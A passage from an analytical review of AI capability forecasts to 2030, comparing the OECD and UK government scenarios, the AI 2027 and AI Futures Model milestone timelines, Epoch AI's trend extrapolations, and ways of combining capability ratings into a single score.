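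These nine ratings come from several different AI systems. The level 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models typically reached level 2. The level 2 for problem-solving comes from specialized planning programs, and the level 2 for robotic intelligence comes from delivery robots and factory systems. An economist who thought the ratings described a single system would imagine one more capable than any that existed in 2024.

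### The four OECD scenarios

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) start from the November 2024 ratings and suggest how far each ability might advance by 2030.

| Ability | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem-solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
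| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

*Highest level that AI systems might reach by 2030. The first column is identical to the ratings for November 2024.*

If progress stalls, AI in 2030 does short, clearly defined tasks and needs a lot of help from people. If it slows, AI can complete computer work that would take a person hours or days. If it continues, AI can carry out many fully digital professional projects that would take a person about a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work. Robots then handle complex tasks in many industries, but mostly lag behind people unless they were built for the role.

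Hobbs and colleagues also describe how each of these futures could come about and compare it with the history of another technology.

| Scenario | Pathway | Historical comparison | Software task AI completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Larger models and more training in reasoning stop bringing gains, or investment collapses, and no major invention makes up for it | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster at about 500 knots | 4 hours |
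| Slows | Current methods mature, returns shrink, and investors pay for less additional computing | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s | 2 days |
| Continues | Computing and data keep growing at current rates, or new algorithms sustain progress | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Growth in computing combines with breakthroughs and with AI's own contribution to AI research | DNA sequencing, where costs fell at an increasing rate | More than a month |

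The task lengths are extrapolated from METR's time horizon measurements and show progress that the levels are too coarse to capture. A simulated robot arm manages three-minute tasks if progress stalls and one-hour tasks if it slows, yet physical manipulation stays at level 2 in both scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues explain that robots that do well in simulations would still struggle in real surroundings, but a twentyfold increase in task length is a lot of progress to leave out of the rating. The levels for language and social interaction are also the same whether progress slows or continues, but the written descriptions differ. AI holds only simple conversations with several people if progress slows, and manages lasting relationships with them if it continues.

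A few of the extrapolated figures look wrong. For example, AI completes scientific reasoning tasks of "more than one month" if progress slows, but tasks of only "one month" if it continues.

### Why the OECD considers all four plausible

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked what AI would reliably be able to do by 2030, what it would still fail at, how much human help it would need, and whether its abilities would improve together or at different rates. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios.

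The interviewees mostly expected something between slowing and continuing progress, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. Some thought AI could plausibly surpass human level by 2030, while others doubted that it would match people even in several decades. They had little confidence in their own predictions.

The published evidence is also mixed. Progress could stall if training in reasoning helps with mathematics and coding but little else. But better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and it would be surprising if such improvements stopped. Progress could slow because each new generation of OpenAI's models has needed roughly a hundred times more computing than the last. However, five large American companies were expected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, presumably because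 they thought further growth would pay.

Chips, data and electricity seem sufficient for current trends to continue until about 2030, when the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Acceleration depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own developers' work, and the trials available in 2025 gave conflicting results. In one study of three large companies, programmers with AI assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks. In another, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise were about 20 per cent slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

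Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. They assign no probabilities because they think the uncertainties make them difficult to estimate. "Plausible" therefore means only that a scenario has not been ruled out, and it could describe a future with a 2 per cent chance or one with a 40 per cent chance. The interviews suggest that the two middle scenarios are more likely than the others, but a reader who sees four columns of equal width might assign each a 25 per cent chance. Even rough probabilities from the nine interviewees would have helped to prevent this.

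The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, which matters most for the stall scenario. That scenario assumes that in 2030 AI will complete four-hour software tasks half the time. Four hours was about double the length AI could manage when the researchers did their calculations, but by February 2026, when the paper came out, METR's estimate for the best system was already about 12 hours. Progress could still stall, but on software tasks it would be at a higher level than the scenario describes.

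The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, uses the four scenarios to describe how capable AI might be by 2030. This gave the scenarios a much larger audience, but it is not independent support for them, because Bengio was one of the nine people Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, and they thank the safety report's writing team for its input.

### The UK's three trajectories and five scenarios

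The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines capability by comparing AI with people across cognitive tasks. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of these tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most of them and does better in certain domains. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Each of the five scenarios follows one of these three trajectories.

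| Scenario | Trajectory | Use of AI | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Widespread, but people give AI little autonomy | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Cheap models that anyone can download let firms automate more | Significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Extensive, with people still involved in most tasks | Many roles disappear and many new ones emerge; unemployment stays stable |
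| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI does most cognitive tasks with little human involvement | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
| Take-Off | Takes off | Rivalry between the United States and China speeds up adoption | Widespread job losses |

The two middle trajectories, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, show the advantage of this design. AI's abilities are almost the same in both, so the difference in unemployment comes from other causes, such as how much autonomy firms give AI. Comparing them shows ministers that job losses may not follow automatically from better AI. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also disagreed much more about the effects of AI than about its pace.

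Cognitive tasks are hard to count. Handling an insurance claim could be one task on one list and twenty on another. If AI could do fifteen of the twenty but couldn't be trusted with the whole claim, it would match people at most of the tasks on the long list and none on the short one. The Government Office for Science doesn't provide a list, so two departments could agree about everything AI could do and still disagree about which trajectory the world was on.

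The written descriptions are more informative. In both slow scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. It matches a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks but remains weak at open-ended work. Robots do repetitive precision work in factories. The software abilities are close to the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, while the assistant and robot abilities fit its slow-progress scenario. A department that combined the UK's "slow" scenarios with the LEAP panel's forecasts for "slow progress" would therefore be mixing two very different kinds of AI.

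Robots aren't part of the trajectories' definitions, but the description of each trajectory covers them. If progress continues, robots do some work around people in changing surroundings but are rare outside industry. An annex from the Government Office for Science summarizes what AI can do on each trajectory, so that a health or transport department can write more detailed scenarios for its own field while keeping the same assumptions about AI as the rest of government.

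### What changed from the first UK edition

The first set of scenarios dates from 2023. More than 70 experts helped identify five major uncertainties, and the team took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense. This left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

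The 2026 edition keeps this framework but has new scenarios and entirely new evidence. The Government Office for Science explains that AI's capabilities, investment in AI and the number of people using it had all grown enormously since 2023. China had also become the leader in models that anyone can download, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth.

The new edition treats the effect of AI on jobs as a separate uncertainty. It used to be part of adoption, which made it hard to describe a country where everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs. The new Augmented Growth scenario describes such a country. The first edition had no largely benign scenario, and the Office added this one to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Neither edition includes new action by the UK government.

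The first edition usefully contrasted two futures with equally capable AI but very different levels of use. None of the new scenarios combines very capable AI with little use. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that better AI would lead to more adoption, but acknowledges that laws, culture or scarce computing could prevent this. A department worried that its staff won't use the excellent systems it buys would have to write that scenario itself.

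The new edition also has no scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even its lowest capability score means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, and progress slows only after 2028. The OECD paper, published four months earlier, treated a plateau as plausible. The UK team had newer evidence, including METR's 12-hour figure, which may explain part of the difference. But rapid progress up to February 2026 does not show that progress will continue until 2028. Slow Burn covers some consequences of a stall, such as a fall in the value of AI companies and very little economic growth from AI, but it would be less useful to an education department deciding whether to keep teaching skills that only stronger AI would replace.

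The OECD and UK scenarios for continuing progress are very similar. In both, AI takes general directions from people, works independently within set limits, and can complete tasks that take a person about a month. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the teams shared some advisers. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to produce the British scenarios, and one of its staff was among the nine people the OECD interviewed.

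### What a capability profile adds

The OECD's nine ratings form a capability profile, which can show differences that a single label would hide. In the scenario where progress slows, language rises to level 4 while robotic intelligence stays at level 2. A government that knew only that progress had been "slow" could not tell whether to expect changes in translation agencies or in warehouses.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* applies the same idea to occupations. It compares AI's current abilities with those each occupation requires, and a smaller gap means greater exposure. Gaps are smallest for occupations involving routine information processing and administration, and largest for those that depend on judgement, responsibility and understanding other people. Some occupations are mainly exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots, so their workers could need help at different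 times.

The stall scenario also supplies the low option that Bouchard found missing from the LEAP question. Its starting point can also be observed. LEAP respondents disagreed about how far AI in 2025 was from the slow-progress scenario, but researchers can test existing systems and argue about the results. This requires someone to keep the ratings up to date. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but the scenarios published that February still use November 2024 ratings as the levels for 2025.

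### Whether the levels are comparable

The ratings in a column of the OECD's table don't show whether AI is better at one ability than another. A 3 for vision and a 3 for creativity have no common unit, and the scales use different human standards. Level 5 for vision is ordinary human sight, but level 5 for creativity requires work on a par with world-class creators, and the general population's creativity is level 4. An AI system that wrote as inventively as most people would therefore be rated one level lower than one that saw as well as most people, even though both would match ordinary human ability.

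The OECD points out that its scales are inconsistent about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts. Systems overcome it at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but at level 3 of the metacognition scale they can already critically evaluate their own knowledge, which should remove much of the problem. A single improvement could therefore raise AI by one level on one scale and have no effect on the other.

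Some of the examples make this worse. In a level 1 metacognition task, a robot works out whether it can cook a cold soup for guests who can't have lactose, and how long that would take. In a level 5 task, an assistant finds a file whose name refers to an eclipse and emails it to someone called Jason. Most people would guess the reverse order. The scale concerns how much a task requires a system to monitor its own thinking, not how difficult the task is overall, but it is still hard to see why the email requires more self-monitoring than the soup. In 2030, experts who relied on the examples could rate AI very differently from experts who relied on the general descriptions.

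The way the experts built the scales also makes AI's abilities look more even than they are. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining challenges at the upper ones, which the OECD acknowledges is why every ability received a 2 or a 3. In 2024, language models could discuss almost any subject in dozens of languages, while robots struggled outside structured surroundings. Their ratings differ by only one level, so the profile shows that language is ahead without showing by how much.

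The interviews for the scenario paper give another reason not to read a two-level rise as twice the progress of a one-level rise. The experts expected rapid improvement in language and comparatively slow progress in metacognition and in solving problems beyond narrow fields such as mathematics. Yet if progress continues, language rises by only one level and the other two abilities rise by two. The ratings may still be reasonable, because the lower levels of one scale could be much easier to climb than the upper levels of another.

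Comparisons along a row are safer because they concern a single ability. Vision at level 4 is better than vision at level 3, whatever those levels mean on the creativity scale, so the table can show how one ability differs between scenarios. Judgements within one scale can still vary. The size of each step matters again when a measure combines several abilities into a single figure, as the exposure measure does with its gaps.

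### Whether the abilities still move together

Hobbs and colleagues describe twelve of the 1,953,125 (5^9) profiles possible with nine abilities at five levels each. Their four main scenarios assume that each ability keeps roughly its current pace relative to the others, so faster progress raises nearly all of them. Seven of the nine abilities are one level higher in "continues" than in "slows", and all nine are higher in "accelerates" than in "continues".

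Eight variants, two for each scenario, allow for more uneven progress. "Simple Robots" starts from the scenario in which progress slows and raises only physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, by one level each. "Digital-Only AI" has the same language, reasoning and memory capabilities as the scenario in which progress continues, but its robots are no better than those of 2024.

"Forgetful AI", perhaps the most instructive variant, begins with continuing progress but assumes that AI never learns to remember well. Knowledge and problem-solving both fall from level 4 to level 3, and social interaction falls from 3 to 2, because a system that forgets a conversation cannot build on it or maintain a relationship. A scenario writer who rated each ability separately could easily combine poor memory with excellent social skills. Considering why an ability has fallen behind makes the writer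 more likely to notice which others depend on it.

The variants for accelerating progress differ less from one another. One raises robots to human level, and the other takes AI's cognitive abilities beyond it. Neither combines human-level cognitive work with clumsy robots, although many respondents to the economics survey imagined a future much like that when asked about rapid progress. "Digital-Only AI" comes closest, but its problem-solving reaches only level 4. Someone who expects excellent software and poor robots in 2030 would have to choose between that scenario, where the software is too weak, and one where robots have climbed two levels.

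## Scenarios built from dated milestones and extrapolated trends

The OECD, British and LEAP scenarios all describe different levels of AI capability at a fixed date. Forecasters can instead fix a series of milestones and estimate when AI will reach each one. Someone who expects excellent software and poor robots in 2030 can then give the software milestones earlier dates than the robotics ones, instead of choosing the closest scenario.

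The best-known example is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The company builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses them to build better ones. By April 2027 it has a superhuman programmer, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over.

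*AI 2027* presents its story as its authors' best guess, but they saw 2027 as only the single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that he thinks it is worth working out a specific future in detail even if that future is unlikely.

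### From automated coding to superintelligence

Most of the authors work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In December 2025 the nonprofit released the *AI Futures Model*, which gives a range of possible dates for each milestone instead of one story.

| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
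| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research, and chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

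The automated-coder milestone doesn't need a specified job length or success rate, because an employer choosing between its engineers and its AI would weigh cost, speed and reliability together. But no company has to make this choice, since it can keep both. Outsiders would therefore have to judge what a company would do if it could keep only one.

### How a trend becomes a date

The model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a stated success rate. The simplest version assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate and guesses how long it must be for an automated coder:

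months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 4 months and required a horizon of one year at 80 per cent success. The longest horizon METR had reported at that success rate by May was about 3.1 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 645-fold. At Kokotajlo's rate, that takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, so the horizon would reach one year in mid-2029.

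A large error in the required horizon changes this date surprisingly little. Kokotajlo had previously required a horizon of three years instead of one, which would add only about six months. In December he had wondered whether one month would be enough or AI would need a hundred years. The second horizon is 1,200 times as long as the first, but at this doubling time AI would reach it less than three and a half years later. The doubling time matters more. With his earlier estimate of 5.5 months, the 37 months become 51.

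The full model allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. It also allows each doubling to take less time than the last. The Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, and the model reaches any required horizon before then. When Kokotajlo tried a constant doubling time in December 2025, his date for an automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

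Few of these inputs come directly from data, and the Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. It runs the model many times with different values to get a probability for each date. Errors in the model's structure are harder to account for. With Lifland's median inputs, the Project's earlier model put a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone) in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Two more years came from slower growth in computing power and staff and from counting the computing power that experiments need. Only about one year came from revised inputs, so most of the change had little to do with new evidence about AI.

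In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) added a method they prefer, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

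The data behind these inputs are poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029. The doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first number is a median among heavy users of the company's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable.

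A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. However, the same few people chose the inputs for every method. As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

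### Two forecasters and their revisions

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032. By April 2026, these dates had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because METR's measurements had kept rising quickly and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time in response. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Outside the benchmarks, sales of Anthropic's coding agent had reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

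Lifland's dates are later mainly because he adds time for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. He had made the same adjustment to the earlier model, and was glad of it when the bug was found. His December forecast also spanned decades, with a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2085.

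The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that the two forecasters' predictions were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". The two forecasters share definitions, data and a model, so most of the usual explanations for disagreement don't apply.

The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some authors had assumed this, but the Project's documentation had implied the opposite. LEAP panellists had to account for the possibility that governments would slow AI down, so the Project's dates should be somewhat earlier even if both groups agree about the technology.

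A much bigger revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 per cent chance of one arriving before 2029. The authors published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the conclusion.

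Such a large revision depends heavily on one investigation of one company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate compares progress since October 2025 with the preceding year and a half, and that it includes models Anthropic has not released. One could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, without a lasting acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, which outsiders need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz found the report convincing, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

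### Grading AI 2027

A dated scenario can be compared with events as they happen. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), a review by the scenario's own authors, gives each of 15 numerical predictions a pace, where 100 per cent means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50 per cent means that it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario has OpenBrain's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April, reached $500 billion in October. This took more than twice as long as predicted, so the valuation prediction scored 44 per cent.

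| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems | 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent, from a start of 72 | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44 per cent |
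| Time horizon at 80 per cent success | Two versions, because the published graph contained an error | Between the two | 104 per cent of the corrected version, 66 per cent of the published one |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Steady growth from the level assumed in early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about that starting level | 17 per cent |

The Project sorted the predictions into categories, averaged each category and then averaged the results. Different combinations of means and medians gave between 58 and 66 per cent, which the Project summarized as roughly 65. Without the categories, the mean of the 15 predictions would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. The Project preferred categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was growing mostly on pace but which it considered a less central measure of progress.

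The pace can be turned into a new date for any event in the story:

new date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the event in the story) / pace

The Project uses the start of 2027 as the date for the automation of coding, 1.75 years after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, coding would be automated after 2.7 years, at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the Project moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

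But the formula slows down every event by the same factor. The valuation score alone would put the automation of coding in early 2029, and the 17 per cent score alone would put it in mid-2035. The choice of score matters because events in the story cause one another. A company can automate coding even if investors undervalue it, but the burst of progress in 2027 has no cause if AI does little to speed up research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this speedup was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65 per cent figure mostly reflected less relevant measures.

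Kokotajlo replied that 17 per cent made the error look worse than it was. METR's study had not come out when he and his colleagues wrote the story, so they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Since then, he argued, its contribution had grown about as quickly as they expected, but from a lower level. (Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, though he also called the number very low, so he probably meant 17 per cent as fast.)

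For example, suppose a runner is expected to go from the 10-kilometre mark to the 20-kilometre mark in an hour, but she starts at the beginning of the course and covers 10 kilometres in that time. She has run as fast as expected, but this method gives her a pace of zero because she has only just reached the place where she was supposed to start. The score doesn't show whether a runner is slow or started further back, although only a slow runner will fall further behind.

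The August regrading put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Progress had not necessarily sped up, because the Project had also dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where actual progress had lagged. The largest error was now in the prediction for public awareness of AI, which had hardly risen in the Project's chosen survey. A commenter on the August post suggested leaving that category out of any forecast of capability, because low public awareness does not slow AI progress. AI's contribution to AI progress had been among the measures furthest behind the story in February, but in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. Nobody can observe this quantity directly, and the November figure came from METR's estimate rather than the Project's own, so some of the swing probably reflects the change in evidence.

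The authors think most of the story's descriptions of 2025 also held up, although they admit that some were already true when they published. But the leading American companies were at most two months apart, rather than the story's three to nine. The story also has China merging its main AI projects in mid-2026; by August the authors had seen no sign of this, and a multiplier can't represent an event that doesn't happen.

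### Epoch AI's trends to 2030

*AI in 2030*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in September 2025, sets a fixed date and derives its milestones from trends. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much computing power as training those of 2025. The cluster needed would cost about $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power. Epoch AI checked whether enough money, data, chips and electricity would be available, and found no convincing reason why growth would have to stop before 2030.

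The next step is to find benchmarks on which AI already improves with more computing power, and to extend those trends. This method predicts that by 2030, AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs that a computer can check. In molecular biology, it will answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures and predict more accurately how molecules fold and interact. Weather forecasts will also continue to improve.

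Epoch AI treats these abilities as a minimum. The list omits proving substantial new theorems autonomously because AI showed little improvement at this in 2025, which left no trend to extend, and not because Epoch AI predicts that AI will fail at it. Without a trend to extend, the method also can't give a date for AGI. It could be too optimistic if benchmarks don't represent real work well. AI that speeds up AI research appears in the report only as a possible reason for the trends to break, but it is central to the AI Futures Model. This probably explains much of why scientists have excellent tools in Epoch AI's 2030 but may be obsolete by then under the AI Futures Model.

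Epoch AI separates capability from deployment most clearly in its discussion of medicine. Approval is so slow that any drug approved by 2030 after the usual clinical trials was already in development in 2025, no matter how good AI becomes at designing new ones. Software and mathematics require far fewer experiments and no trials, so Epoch AI expects digital research to advance proportionally more than research in the physical world. The uneven progress in this forecast is due as much to trials and laboratory work as to any weakness in AI.

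Google DeepMind commissioned the report, but the conclusions are Epoch AI's own. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Independence clearly matters when the forecast is that continued spending on computing power will pay off.

### The dispute over chained milestones

Supporters argue that dated chains force critics to be specific. Someone who finds superintelligence in 2027 absurd can say which step they doubt: that AI will automate coding, that automated coding will make research much faster, or that faster research will produce general ability. They can then watch for evidence about that step. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed its scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also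 invites anyone who disagrees with a forecast to bet against it.

A chain of milestones can be useful even if it never comes true in full. Kokotajlo checks whether events are moving in roughly the direction *AI 2027* describes, then adjusts his dates for their speed. He had some success with an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who owns that blog, coauthored *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent, and one good forecast may be partly luck.

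Critics reply that a reader can accept every step and still end up believing something very unlikely, because a long chain of steps, like a long list of milestones, will probably go wrong somewhere. *AI 2027* adds to this risk because it was written in stages, and each stage had only to be a plausible continuation of the ones before. It doesn't claim equal confidence in every stage. The accompanying war game for officials and researchers begins in April 2027, which *AI 2027* describes as the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, governments might do almost anything.

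A reader of Second Thoughts raised a related objection to the grading. He sees *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work, and he argues that correctly predicting the first is little evidence for the second. Lifland expects some evidence about a sudden acceleration to appear before it happens, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation. METR's November estimate is evidence of this kind. It makes the second story more likely than it seemed in February, but it concerns the speed of AI research rather than office work.

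Readers can also reasonably distrust a chain without being able to say which step is wrong. According to a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a detailed 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra was badly off mainly because it assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Similarly, a reader in April 2025 who distrusted the Project's model but hadn't found the bug would have looked right that December, when the date moved back by five years, and much less right the following November. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential models by attacking their main assumptions and publishing how much the results depend on each one.

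The other main objection is that the early milestones are all about coding. One reader of the August update questioned whether a speed-up could show that a company no longer needs its programmers. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The uplift is 20, the value Kokotajlo uses for an automated coder. But if the company fired its programmers, nobody would do the last 5 per cent, and the company might not be able to finish anything. The full AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually learn to do every coding task, which is plausible, but a trend in uplift doesn't show when AI will learn the last ones.

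The evidence is even thinner outside coding. Lifland says everyone agrees that automating AI research also takes skills other than coding. Some people expect automated coding to help AI acquire those skills quickly, while others expect AI that is good enough at coding to be nearly good enough at the rest. The model tracks skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, but the Project describes the model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough. The model also doesn't cover automation of chip design or production, so Lifland allows for it by shortening his own forecasts of the time from an automated coder to superintelligence. None of the five milestones requires a robot, so physical tasks such as unloading a dishwasher need a separate forecast.

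## Measured capability and the attempt to summarise it in one number

Anyone who wants an overall label has to combine the dates or ratings for each domain. Suppose that in 2030 AI matches the rapid scenario in research, problem-solving and agency, the moderate one in creativity and the slow one in robotics. Scoring slow as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3 gives ratings of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The overall label could then be slow, moderate or rapid, depending on which of four simple rules is used to combine them.

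| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4, moderate | How far has AI advanced on average, if every domain and every step counts equally? |
| Median | 3, rapid | What level has AI reached in at least three of the five domains? |
| Most common level | 3, rapid | Which scenario fits the most domains? |
| Minimum | 1, slow | What level has AI reached in every domain? |

A hotel owner who wants to know whether AI could run the whole building needs the minimum score across domains, because an AI that can't change the sheets can't run a hotel, however well it plans. An economist who wants to compare this year's figure with last year's would probably use the mean, which moves a little whenever any domain moves. In the LEAP question, panellists choose the best overall match without a rule for combining the domains, so two of them could agree about every domain in 2030 and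 still vote for different scenarios.

The mean also assumes that the steps between levels are equal. If the rapid scenario is so far ahead that it should score 10 rather than 3, the mean becomes 6.6, which is closer to rapid than to moderate. The median and the minimum depend only on the order of the levels, so they stay the same. But if agency were one level lower, the median would fall a whole level, from rapid to moderate, while the mean on the original scale would fall only from 2.4 to 2.2.

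### Weighting by economic value

Equal weights make creativity as important as robotics, although people spend far more on driving, cleaning and building than on novels and songs. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points among the domains, and those answers could supply more realistic weights. Suppose creativity gets 5 per cent of the weight and the rest is split between robotics and the three domains with rapid progress. The weighted mean is then closest to rapid if robotics gets less than 22.5 per cent, to moderate if it gets between 22.5 and 72.5 per cent, and to slow if it gets more.

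These weights would change as AI improved. If AI made software and legal advice almost free, people would spend a larger share of their money on things it couldn't do, such as plumbing. An index that updated its weights every year would then give more weight to robotics, and it could fall even though no AI system had got worse. With fixed weights the index would not fall, but the weights would eventually stop matching how people spent their money.

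A weighted mean is also a poor summary when a job needs several capabilities at once. Building a house takes both plans and bricklaying, and once there are enough plans, better ones add little until bricks can be laid faster. The economic value of AI in building might therefore be closer to its lowest score across these tasks than to any mean of the scores.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

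*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to score AI across many mental abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The overall score weights the abilities equally, at ten points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

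| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
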